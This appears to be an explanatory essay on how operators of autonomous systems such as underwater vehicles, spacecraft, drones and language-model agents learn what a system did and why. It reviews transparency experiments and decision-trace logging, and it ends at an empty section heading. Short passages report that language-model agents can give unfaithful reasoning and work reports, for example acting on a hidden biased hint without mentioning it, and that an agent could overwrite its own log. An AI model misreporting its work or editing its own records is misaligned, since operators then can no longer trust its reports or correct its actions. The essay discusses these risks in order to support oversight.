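# Status reports and explanations from autonomous systems: how operators learn what a system did and why

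## What a status report says and what an explanation says

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its actions without waiting for a human command. Examples include spacecraft, underwater vehicles, and software agents that run for hours on their own. The operator, who is responsible for directing the system and judging its behaviour, is often far away or busy, and so depends on accounts of what the system did. Some of these accounts are status reports, which give the value of something in or around the system, such as a depth, a battery charge, or the name of the current task. Others are explanations, which are claims that certain reasons produced a decision. Engineers build the two with different tools, and operators misread them in different ways.

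When an underwater vehicle on a survey begins to spiral upwards, its depth reading shows the operator that it is rising, but not why. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) reproduce an exchange from MIRIAM, a chat interface for such vehicles from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, in which the operator asks "Why are you spiralling up?" and gets the answer "to do a GPS fix". A vehicle has to surface for a GPS fix because GPS signals do not travel through seawater.

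*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) prints a longer version of the dialogue in full. The vehicle first spirals down to its survey depth of 16 metres. When it spirals up again and the operator asks why, MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, a GPS fix or a move to the vehicle's safe depth of 5 metres, each with medium confidence (between 40% and 80%). When the operator asks again later, only the GPS fix remains, now with high confidence. Until the vehicle passes 5 metres, a rising track fits both reasons equally well, so the operator can have correct depth readings and still be wrong about why the vehicle is rising.

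### How each account can be false

A status report is false if the value it gives is wrong, as when the gauge reads 12 metres and the vehicle is at 9. The vehicle's reasons don't affect whether the report is true. An explanation, however, is false if the vehicle would have made the same decision without the stated reason. If it would have spiralled up with no GPS fix due, then "to do a GPS fix" was not why it did so, even if a fix was due.

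An explanation can be true even when it cites a false value. In 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli during the descent. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, the radar altimeter worked, but the unit that measures rotation stuck at its maximum reading for about one second, longer than engineers expected. This made the software's estimate of the lander's orientation badly wrong, and combining that estimate with the radar data produced an altitude below ground. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and switched on its ground equipment. It fell freely from about 3.7 kilometres, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. "Altitude: below ground" is a false status report, but "It released the parachute because its altitude estimate was below ground" is a true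 explanation. "The altitude estimate is negative" was also true, so whether a negative reading is correct depends on whether the data channel is labelled as the altitude or as the software's estimate of it.

The removal rule for explanations needs some correction before an engineer can use it. Lawyers call it the but-for test (but for the act, the injury would not have happened). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes two well-known cases where the test gives the wrong answer, and both could occur on a vehicle.

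The controller might be programmed to surface the vehicle whenever a GPS fix is due or it detects a leak. If both conditions hold, the vehicle would still ascend without either one alone. By the plain test, neither was a reason for the ascent, which is absurd. Halpern's example of this problem is a forest fire with both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The definition he worked out with Judea Pearl handles it by also changing the other factor. Without the leak, the ascent does depend on whether a fix is due, so the fix counts as a cause. The leak counts as a cause by the same argument.

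The harder case is a backup that never ran. If the controller checks the GPS rule first and stops at the first rule that matches, the leak rule plays no part in the ascent. But it would have raised the vehicle if no fix had been due, so by the plain test the fix again made no difference. The test can be corrected by adding a variable for whether the leak rule fired and holding it at its actual value of 0 while removing the fix. The vehicle then stays down, so the fix was the reason. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later definition of Halpern's that works this way, keeping chosen variables at their actual values. This requires a more detailed record, because a log that lists only the conditions (fix due, leak present) doesn't show whether the leak rule fired.

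An account is faithful if it matches what the system did or, for an explanation, how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people. They imagine a language system that highlights parts of its input as the reasons for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because highlighted punctuation makes them doubt the wrong answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. So a reader's approval or improved performance can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

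Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation approximates the process and loses information. They ask for a graded measure of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. The field has not settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results vary by task and model.

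### Where an account comes from

The United States Geological Survey (USGS) defines telemetry as the collection of measurements at remote points and their automatic transmission to receiving equipment for monitoring. For an autonomous system, telemetry also includes messages about the software's own state. *Telemetry*, a page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes a chain from the sensor through signal conditioning, encoding and transmission to the final display. A value can go wrong at any link. Schiaparelli's trouble began at the sensor, while MIRIAM's first trials on a real vehicle, in a Scottish sea loch, had a problem further along the chain. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) reports that the vehicle's messages had a different format from the simulator's, and that MIRIAM relayed the mission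 plan and objectives correctly but not the GPS location. Instrumentation also records only what somebody thought to record, so a log full of accurate depths may hold nothing about the decision to ascend.

A program can derive an explanation from the decision mechanism itself. If a controller works by goals and rules, the program can trace an action back to the ones that led to it. The risk is that the program uses a substitute for the decision mechanism. MIRIAM takes its reasons from a decision tree based on an expert's spoken commentary on recorded missions, not from the vehicle's own decision code. Its answer "To do a GPS fix" is therefore what an expert would say about a vehicle in that situation. The expert may well be right, but if someone rewrote the vehicle's surfacing rules, the answer would stay the same until someone rewrote the tree too.

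A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a system's decisions so that people can explain them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that judging a surrogate by its outputs treats two mechanisms that always agree in tests as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the surrogate correspond to nothing in the original system.

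An explanation based on the system's real mechanism may not be useful either. Sakai and Nagai (2021) note in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that displaying a robot's learned policy shows which action it takes in which state, but that the only reason available for an action is then that it should maximise the robot's cumulative reward. That reason applies to every action the robot takes, so it doesn't explain why the robot took a particular one.

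The system can also write the account itself. Agents built on language models routinely do this, in the reasoning text before an answer and in the work reports at the end of a job. Such an account can misstate plain facts as well as reasons. It is more output from the same model, and Šekrst and Geld argue that training can reward the answer without requiring the model's description of itself to be accurate. They cite experiments in which researchers put a biased hint into a prompt and the model acted on it without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

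People do something similar. Šekrst and Geld recount a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then, on some trials, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Many participants did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these reasons and the ones people gave for their real choices. The experimenters could catch the error because they had a separate record of the original decision, which an operator with only the agent's own account lacks.

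### When a logged goal is also the reason

Someone who has built one of these systems might object that the line between status and explanation is blurred. If the vehicle's log contains "current goal: GPS fix", that entry is status because it is a value in memory, but it also looks like the reason for the ascent. Real interfaces display such values too. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with a person and displays its current predicted goal and, in a richer version, information about its beliefs.

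The literature doesn't use consistent terms to distinguish status reports from explanations. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) uses the IEEE P7001 standard's definition of transparency, which refers to information relevant to the causes of an action, but focuses on making internal states observable. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review, found that the definitions given in work on transparency, expressivity or predictability agree with those given for explainability. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) makes the clearest distinction, using "transparency" for showing what a robot does and how, which helps a person infer why, and "explainability" for stating the reason directly.

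A log entry that lists a goal is true as long as the goal is in memory, but an explanation that cites the goal is true only if the goal affected what the system did. In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Similarly, a vehicle can carry a pending GPS goal for an hour and then surface because of a leak. Davidson concluded that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this causal view of explanation dominant, though some philosophers hold that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible from the agent's side. The causal view has a practical advantage when an engineer can rerun a machine's decision with one input changed, because the rerun can show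 that an explanation is false.

An explanation also selects among causes. The vehicle could not have ascended without charged batteries and working thrusters, so both pass the removal test, but no operator wants to hear about them. Halpern describes the same habit in law, which under normal circumstances treats lightning as a cause of a forest fire and oxygen as a condition. Which causes an explanation should include depends on what the person expected instead. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from the social sciences, reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than some other case they have in mind, and that they rarely expect the complete cause. Sakai and Nagai imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, sees it head for the pantry, and wonders why it didn't go to the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this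 morning" answers that question, while the fact that the robot had enough charge to reach the pantry does not, though it may be just as true and necessary.

When an operator reads "goal: GPS fix" beside a decreasing depth and concludes that the goal caused the ascent, the operator has supplied the explanation. That conclusion can be wrong even if every value in the log is correct.

### Two ways of being out of contact

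An operator is out of contact when the system's data cannot reach them or when they are not looking at it.

Data from underwater vehicles often cannot get through. Robb and colleagues note that communication deep underwater relies on sound, which has low bandwidth, short range and long delays. The modems in their loch trials had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second, and a surface vehicle picked up the acoustic messages and passed them to the shore over WiFi. They also found that their simulator had treated vehicles as always reachable over WiFi, so MIRIAM's code for discovering vehicles still needed work to handle intermittent connections. Distance also disrupts communication with spacecraft, and ice can keep an underwater vehicle from surfacing to use its radio. These gaps affect explanations as well as status reports, because, as Hastie and colleagues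 observe, intermittent contact may leave more than one possible explanation of what an underwater robot is doing.

In other cases the data arrives and nobody reads it. A software agent might work overnight on a machine with a perfect connection, writing each command to a log that its operator could open at any time. The limit is the operator's attention, not bandwidth. The vehicle's engineer has to decide beforehand which few values are worth sending, while the agent's operator can have the whole record but will probably start the morning with the agent's own summary and may never read the log.

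## Deciding what the operator needs to be told

Pilots of highly automated airliners became known for asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The operator's tasks should determine which answers the interface gives, because different tasks call for different answers. An interface that answered all three questions all the time would use bandwidth and the operator's attention on answers nobody needed at that moment.

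An operator monitoring a vehicle compares what it does with what they expected, so they need its position, current task, and enough of the plan to notice when the vehicle departs from it. To decide whether to intervene, they need to know what the vehicle will do next and how long they have to stop it. To replan, they also need to know the constraints behind the current plan, such as a battery reserve or a closed area, because they may know that one of them no longer applies. An investigator works after the event, usually with days to do it, and wants to know why the vehicle made a decision and what other options it had.

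A requirement for what the operator is told should be testable. "The vehicle shall be transparent" is not, because no test could show that a vehicle had failed to meet it. For the vehicle in MIRIAM's dialogue, a usable requirement would be that the operator can tell, before the vehicle rises past 5 metres, whether it is going up for a GPS fix or only to its safe depth. This sets a deadline, and an engineer can test it by showing operators the screen and asking them which of the two the vehicle is doing.

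### The three levels of the SAT model

Much of the experimental work on this question uses the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, and then project what will happen next.

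Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. A typical display is a map that shows a proposed route as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms it.

Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account. For example, a planner might recommend sending a drone that isn't the nearest one to the target. Chen and colleagues describe a display, proposed by two other researchers, in which the size of each icon shows how soon that vehicle could arrive and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment fits the task. If the nearest drone appears as a large but faint icon, the operator can see why the planner didn't choose it.

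Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success, and how uncertain both of these are.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but the SAT levels don't have to. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3), without the reasoning. This is a useful idea for designing for emergencies, but *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reported that it was still untested.

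Level 1 consists of status reports, and Level 2 is supposed to consist of explanations. Chen and colleagues describe the two levels as the "what" and the "why". But a constraint shown on a screen explains a decision only if something connects the two. A red patch on the map that means "possible shelling here" is a status report about the terrain, while "It turned east because of the shelling zone" is an explanation. Several of the experiments below count the red patch as reasoning.

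Level 3 contains forecasts, which are neither status reports nor explanations. A forecast can be wrong even if the system reports every current value correctly and gives its real reasons. But the operator can later compare the forecast with what happened.

The boundaries between the levels are unclear. Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They also put a fuel display under level 2, although it shows a forecast: how much fuel a new plan would burn, turning red if the plan would take the fuel below the refuelling line. For an engineer, whether an item is a value, a reason or a forecast matters more than its level, because each kind needs a different check.

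### Bad advice in three missions out of eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment with the clearest benefits. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received such information in messages before each mission, so they could catch the errors.

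Each participant worked through eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, through transparent wedges and icons, and through statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

According to Bhaskara's figures, participants who saw only the basic plan accepted correct advice about 76% of the time and rejected wrong advice about 55% of the time. With the reasoning added, the rates were 87% and 67%, and with uncertainty added as well, they were 89% and 81%. Over eight missions, that is roughly 5.5, 6.4 and 6.9 right decisions. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have made 5, only slightly fewer than participants made with the basic plan.

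The statements about uncertainty gave participants something specific to question when the advice was bad, but made almost no difference when it was good. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time from one display to the next.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and separated the forecast from the uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three US military research programmes, reports that participants again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. Bhaskara points out that a 2016 paper by Stowers and colleagues on the same three conditions gave no significance tests for its performance figures. Participants in the 2016 paper rated the display with uncertainty lowest for usability.

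### Weaker results with a robotic squad member

Results from the Autonomous Squad Member project are less encouraging. The squad member is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers on foot. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment with 45 college students, split into three groups of 15. They had to watch the robot's icon move across a map and occasionally answer questions about it.

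The first group saw icons for the state of the robot's battery, perception, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones for shelling, radio conditions and terrain. The third group's display added a forecast of the robot's resources at the end of the route and faded the uncertain zones. Boyce and colleagues compared all three groups on four questions, and the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall test showed some difference between the groups, but follow-up comparisons between displays showed no significant differences. Workload didn't differ either.

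Another question was "Why were the resources reduced?" The first group scored 31% on it, the second 86% and the third 79%. This gap is poor evidence of better understanding, because the first group's screen had no hazard zones on it and the right answer for them would have been "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues decided that this was unfair and dropped the question from the three-way comparison. If an engineer tests an interface by asking about things that only the new version displays, the test will favor the new version.

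In a later study by Selkowitz and colleagues, every participant used four versions of the display while also watching the surroundings for threats. The second version added the robot's top "motivator" (such as saving time or resources), the third added a forecast, and the fourth added information about uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better with the forecast than with the motivator alone. The effects were small, explaining around 6% of the variation in scores. Adding the uncertainty information brought no further improvement.

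The motivator alone made no measurable difference, even on the questions about reasoning. This may be because the most basic display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's decisions. People may also work out a machine's reasons partly from the outcomes it predicts. If a robot forecasts a nearly empty battery on one route and a half-full one on another, its operator can largely infer why it chose the second.

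### Reasons, or just more information?

In all these experiments, the richer display includes everything in the poorer one and adds to it. Participants could therefore score better because they know the agent's reasons or simply because they have more information. For example, one of the reasons in Stowers and colleagues' study was "Hawk is the fastest UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle). A participant could use that fact to compare the two plans without considering whether speed affected the agent's choice.

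Two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader come closest to separating these possibilities. Julia Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated town while handling other tasks, and RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Some participants read only the recommendation. A second group also read a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third group read the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

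In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but none about the proposed one. Those given a reason for the recommendation accepted fewer bad recommendations than those given none. Those who were also told the age of the report did about as badly as those given no reason, perhaps because they were unsure what to do with, say, an hour-old report of fog.

The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. This time the reasons did little to help anyone, and they seemed to hurt people who had said beforehand that they tended to rely on machines.

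Giving a reason largely stopped helping when people knew both routes. If reasons had helped by showing people how the agent decided, they should have kept helping. This suggests that "dense fog" had helped mainly by telling people about the road. The evidence is indirect, because it compares two experiments and the effects in the second depended on personality. But the result with the report's age rules out the simplest alternative, that any extra information improves decisions.

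An operator who knows an agent's real reasons could correct a mistaken one. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a hypothetical agent that plans around three constraints and an operator who knows, from intelligence the agent doesn't have, that one of them is unimportant. If the agent lists its constraints, the operator can tell it to drop that one. A map of correct facts wouldn't be enough, because the operator has to know which facts the agent used. In Mercado and colleagues' task, the agent's errors similarly came from information it had not taken into account, but the displays weren't designed to isolate the effect of giving real reasons.

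A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same facts about routes, vehicles and weather, but show only one group which facts had determined the recommendation. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the explanation. None of the studies above did this. Bhaskara adds that none of the five studies she reviewed tested whether participants ended up with a more accurate picture of how the agent works, although this is how explanations are usually expected to help.

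The supporting information in Mercado and colleagues' study was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. This matters a great deal for real vehicles, because the gain from 55% to 81% in catching bad advice doesn't carry over to operators whose agent gives plausible but false reasons.

### Trust ratings are a poor guide

Many of these studies also asked participants how much they trusted the agent. Chen and colleagues warned from the start against using trust as a measure of success, because trust ought to fall if a display shows that an agent is unreliable. An engineer should want operators to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

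In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants reported more trust in the conditions where they performed worse, and the least in the condition where they caught the most errors. Other studies found that trust rose as displays showed more information, up to a point. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with SAT displays, reports that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. A display designed for high trust ratings might well leave out uncertainty, even though that information helped Mercado and colleagues' participants catch wrong plans.

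The way a display expresses uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues note that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise looks larger when written as a change in odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. They recommend ranges or limits over single probabilities, and cite an air traffic control study by Bass and colleagues in which limits around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than one probability figure. Adding projected flight paths to the same display didn't significantly improve accuracy. MIRIAM's broad confidence bands fit this advice, though "medium" may be too coarse for a decision about battery reserves.

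### Several drones at once

In most of the experiments so far, participants judged one recommendation or followed one robot. Operators in the field may have more to oversee. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate that one person can manage around four or five uncrewed vehicles if the vehicles have a good deal of automation, such as an autopilot.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried on-screen explanations with four search drones. They were encouraged by a driving-simulator study in which Koo and colleagues (2015) compared messages about how an automated car was acting with messages about why. By Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's account, the study found that the "why" was essential to good driving performance. The screen therefore showed each drone's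 reasons without the operator having to ask, for example that it was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist, or that it had started to track because it had recognised a person.

Of the students who reviewed recordings of the first version, 83% couldn't understand or verify all the events that happened at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then cut it down to a short label beside each drone that paired the event with the action. The full explanation, with details such as the change in altitude, opened only if the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold.

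They tested the new version with 78 crowd workers, who each watched one video of about 90 seconds, and with seven people who had experience of flying or developing drones. When one drone correctly reported mist, everybody understood what it was doing and why. In two other videos, two drones reported events at once. With short labels, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events, but with detailed explanations only 48% did. The 78 people were spread over five videos, so that gap amounts to only a few people and the exact figures are not reliable. However, the comments also suggest that short labels worked better. One of the experienced participants had time to read the details for only one of the drones.

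False reports caused more trouble. In one video the drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experienced participants believed it. Crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for the video in which the drone was right about the mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drone's reports. They may be right, but every video included explanations, so the study can't show what people would have believed without them. Ten of the crowd workers' comments on the video with the false report were about how hard it was to recognise objects in the camera footage, which is a simpler reason for believing the drone.

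The confidence threshold, which is meant to save the operator's attention, can also hide details the operator needs. In the video with short labels, one of the two reports was false, but the drone had made it with high confidence, so the threshold hid the supporting details. Some other trigger would have to cover confident errors. One option is to show the camera frame whenever an event changes the mission, however sure the drone is.

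Workload ratings did not reflect the difference between short and detailed explanations. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and effort, the median was 86 for the video with short labels and 84.5 for the one with detailed explanations, compared with 66 and 72.5 for the two videos with a single event. The number of simultaneous events seems to have made the work feel hard, while the length of the explanations affected how much people understood. This casts some doubt on the flat workload scores in the earlier studies, because a display can overload people without their ratings going up. Workload did rise in a study by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 review, where information about sensor accuracy helped people classify targets but made them slower.

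When a drone had a mechanical failure, its status changed to a request for human control and a controller icon began to blink. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would have taken over. The request made clear what they needed to do, and they could act on it without first working out why the drone had failed.

### A worked example for one vehicle

The table below applies this to the survey vehicle from MIRIAM's dialogue. At an assumed climb rate of 0.2 metres per second, the vehicle takes 55 seconds to rise from 16 metres to 5 and 80 seconds to reach the surface. The other times are also illustrative, and an engineer would replace them with figures for the actual vehicle and its link.

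If a vehicle is rising beneath a boat, the operator needs to know whether it will stop at 5 metres or come all the way up, and when, but not why it is rising. Chen and colleagues had this case in mind when they suggested leaving out the reasoning under time pressure. The reason becomes important if the operator has to change the plan. For example, a battery reserve set for rough weather may be unnecessary on a calm day, but the operator can only relax it if they know that it led to the decision.

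| Operator's decision | Information needed | Time available | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: is the survey going to plan? | Depth, position on the survey line, current task, next planned ascent | Several minutes, until the next routine message | Status report |
| Monitoring: is this ascent a normal one? | Whether the vehicle is rising for a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth | 55 seconds | One-line explanation |
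| Intervening: should it stay down because of a boat? | Current depth, the depth where it will stop, time and place of surfacing | Less than 80 seconds, including the time to send a command | Status report and forecast |
| Replanning: should it finish the last survey lines or come home? | Battery charge now, expected range of charge at the end of each option, the constraint that ruled out the other option | About 10 minutes | Forecast and explanation |
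| Investigating: why did it surface four times when the plan had two ascents? | For each ascent, the inputs, the goals and the rule that fired, as well as the rules that did not fire | Days | Explanation, with the decision trace to check it against |

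## Recording state and decisions on board

An investigator who wants to know why a vehicle surfaced four times instead of the planned two needs records the vehicle made at the time. Engineers must decide what it records before anyone knows which ascent will need explaining. This choice matters especially on spacecraft, because nobody can go and inspect the machine afterwards.

### Channels, event records and data products

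In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues describe three types of data that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) use to monitor a spacecraft's condition.

A channel is a series of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the battery voltage every ten seconds. The quantity can come from a hardware sensor or from software, as with the amount of free memory. Operators can use a channel to check what the voltage was at 14:05 and whether it was falling. Missions have used channels since the earliest flights, and still use them more than the other two types. But a channel can miss events between two samples. If a camera resets and recovers within four seconds, a ten-second power channel may look normal.

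An event record is a time-stamped message about a single event on board, such as "camera reset during observation 12". The message text usually also includes some information about the spacecraft's state. An event that no programmer foresaw may leave no record.

Data products are larger files with many kinds of content. One example is a memory snapshot, which copies everything in a part of the computer's memory at one moment. Snapshots are large, but operators can use them to answer questions that nobody thought of in advance.

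Nobody can read all of this as it arrives, so programs on the ground check it against rules and raise an alarm when something breaks one. The simplest check compares one channel with a maximum or minimum. Others look for forbidden combinations, such as two activities that must never overlap. Rounds, a tool used for the Mars 2020 mission, also checks event records and the order in which a system changes state (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*). It could raise an alarm if, for example, an instrument started measuring without first warming up. An engineer has to write the rules for all these checks beforehand.

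### When every reading is normal

If a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, engineers can predict its readings closely, and matching readings are good evidence that it did what they asked. This works less well when the spacecraft chooses its own activities. Castano and colleagues (2023) point out that a small change in the spacecraft's condition or surroundings can lead to a very different series of activities, and that each series can be a valid way to carry out the operators' intent.

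In one scenario from the research, a spacecraft on an imagined mission to Neptune has a ranked list of targets to photograph on Neptune's moon Triton. Its camera resets, one observation takes longer than expected, and the planner skips lower-ranked targets so that the spacecraft can still photograph the ones it will never pass again.

Suppose the fifth target is missing from the pictures that reach Earth, and the power, temperature and pointing readings were normal throughout. The planner may have been right to skip the target, somebody may have entered the wrong priority for it, or the planner may have overestimated how long the photograph would take. The readings would be the same in all three cases. An event record of "target 5 skipped" would show that the planner had made a decision and that the camera hadn't failed, but not whether the decision was a good one.

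A planner can also hide a failing part by working around it. If a battery loses capacity, the planner may spread the tasks that use the most power over more hours. This keeps the voltage above its limit, so no alarm goes off. A limit check on a quantity that the planner controls is therefore a weak test of the hardware.

In another of the Neptune scenarios, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn. The fault-protection software interrupts a camera observation to compensate, and the planner reschedules the observation for later. An operator who checks only that the observation took place will miss the interruption. They need to know about it because whatever raised the power use could do so again at a worse moment.

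The remedy is to record every recovery, with the reading that triggered it and the tasks it displaced. Operators can then count the recoveries. If the planner postponed two tasks a week for lack of power in March and ten a week in June, something is probably wrong with the power supply, even if every channel has stayed within its limits.

Castano and colleagues expect that operators of autonomous spacecraft will need new kinds of data, including the inputs to the decision software and compact snapshots of the planner's state. In a simulation lasting several days, they tested mock-ups of tools for displaying this data, and they report that spacecraft operators could confidently interpret the planner's decisions. This is encouraging, but confident operators can still be mistaken, and the tools have not yet been used on a real mission.

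### The fields of a decision trace

A decision trace records the inputs, goals, options and rules that a decision used. The table below gives two examples with invented values, one for a rover that meets a rock and one for a software agent that has to free disk space on a server.

| Field | Rover avoiding a rock | Software agent freeing disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Images taken 10:42:05, decision made 10:42:07 | Tool call made 02:14:31 |
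| Software version | Navigation software 4.2, settings file 118 | Exact model version, version of the surrounding program, standing instructions 31 |
| Goals and priorities | 1. Keep tilt below 20°. 2. Finish the day with at least 30% battery. 3. Reach waypoint 7 by 14:00 | "Free 20 GB on the build server. Don't touch the backups." |
| Inputs as the system perceived them | Rock 2.4 m ahead, 0.35 m high. Slope 24° to the left, 11° to the right. Battery 62% | The full text given to the model, including a folder listing: old builds 23 GB, backups 60 GB |
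| Options considered | A: straight on. B: around the left, 6 m. C: around the right, 9 m. D: stop and wait for the operator | Unknown. Tools available: list, delete, run script |
| Constraint that ruled each out | A: rock exceeds 0.25 m clearance. B: tilt would exceed 20°. C and D: none (scores 0.8 and 0.3) | Unknown. Permission rules blocked no calls |
| Action chosen | C | Delete, with the old-builds folder as the argument |
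| Result | Back on the planned route at 10:49, maximum tilt 12° | Tool returned "success". Free space rose by 23 GB |

The rover's trace needs to record both when the rover got its information and when it made its decision, because the information may be old by then. A two-second delay is harmless if the rover is tracking a rock, but would matter if it were tracking a moving vehicle.

The record of the software version has to include the settings. If an engineer raises the tilt limit from 20° to 25°, the rover will go left around the same rock even though the program hasn't changed.

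A trace can include goals and priorities only if somebody has written them down. Castano and colleagues note that missions don't currently record explicitly how goals relate to each other, and that teams work this out in discussion. An onboard planner has no access to that discussion, so it needs the ranking of goals as data, which the trace can then copy.

The trace should record the input values that the software used, even if they were wrong. Suppose the slope on the left was really 12°. The recorded 24° still explains why the rover went right, and the engineer then knows to check the slope estimate. If the trace contained the corrected slope instead, the rover would seem to have ignored a shorter, safe route. For the same reason, the logging code should copy the variables that the software used in the decision rather than recalculate them.

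The list of options lets an operator tell whether the planner rejected a route or never considered it. The rover could perhaps have driven over a flat patch further to the right, but if that route isn't on the list, no constraint ruled it out. For each option that a constraint did rule out, the trace should give the option's value and the constraint's limit. Many planners stop checking an option once it breaks one constraint. The trace should then mark the remaining constraints as "not checked", because an operator could easily read a blank as a pass. Options C and D broke no constraints, so the trace needs their scores to show why the rover chose C.

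The action and its result belong in separate fields. "Go around the right" is the command the planner issued, while the channels for wheel rotation and tilt show whether the rover carried it out.

With all of this recorded, an engineer on the ground can rerun the decision with the left slope set to 12° and see whether the rover would have turned left. Parts of such a trace already exist for real rovers. According to Castano and colleagues' 2023 paper, a tool called Caspian displays the paths that the Perseverance rover's navigation software computed, along with its terrain heights and the places it marked as dangerous.

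A rover's planner may examine thousands of paths, and recording each one in full could fill the storage. One compromise is to keep full entries for the best few and a count for the rest, such as "412 paths rejected for tilt". The rover can store more than it sends to Earth, so the capacity of the link doesn't have to limit what it records.

### Records for a software agent

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, read a file or send a message. The model writes each request as text, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. That program should keep the log, because it handles every call and result. A log kept by the agent would be no more reliable than the agent's reports on its work, and an agent with permission to edit the log could overwrite part of it, even by accident.

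The program should store the exact model version, along with the settings and standing instructions. When another company hosts the model, the same product name can refer to a different release a month later.

The record should also include the text that the model actually received. On a long job, the conversation can grow beyond what the model can take in at once, so the program running the model may shorten or drop earlier parts. If the program dropped the instruction "Don't touch the backups", the model made its next decision without seeing it. An operator who read only the original request could not tell that the instruction was missing.

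The most useful part of the rover's column in the table is the list of options with the constraint that ruled each one out. The agent's column is weakest here because a language model doesn't produce such a list. The model's written reasoning may mention alternatives, and the program should keep that text but label it as the model's writing. The program can reliably record which tools the model had and which calls a permission rule blocked.

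Some tool calls also involve many actions. If the agent writes a script of a hundred commands and runs it, the program may record only one call. The operating system can log the individual commands and file changes, and the operator will need that log to find out which command deleted something. A result of "success" may mean only that the command finished without an error. In the table, the separate measurement of free space is better evidence that the deletion worked.

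### Mars Polar Lander: no data from the descent

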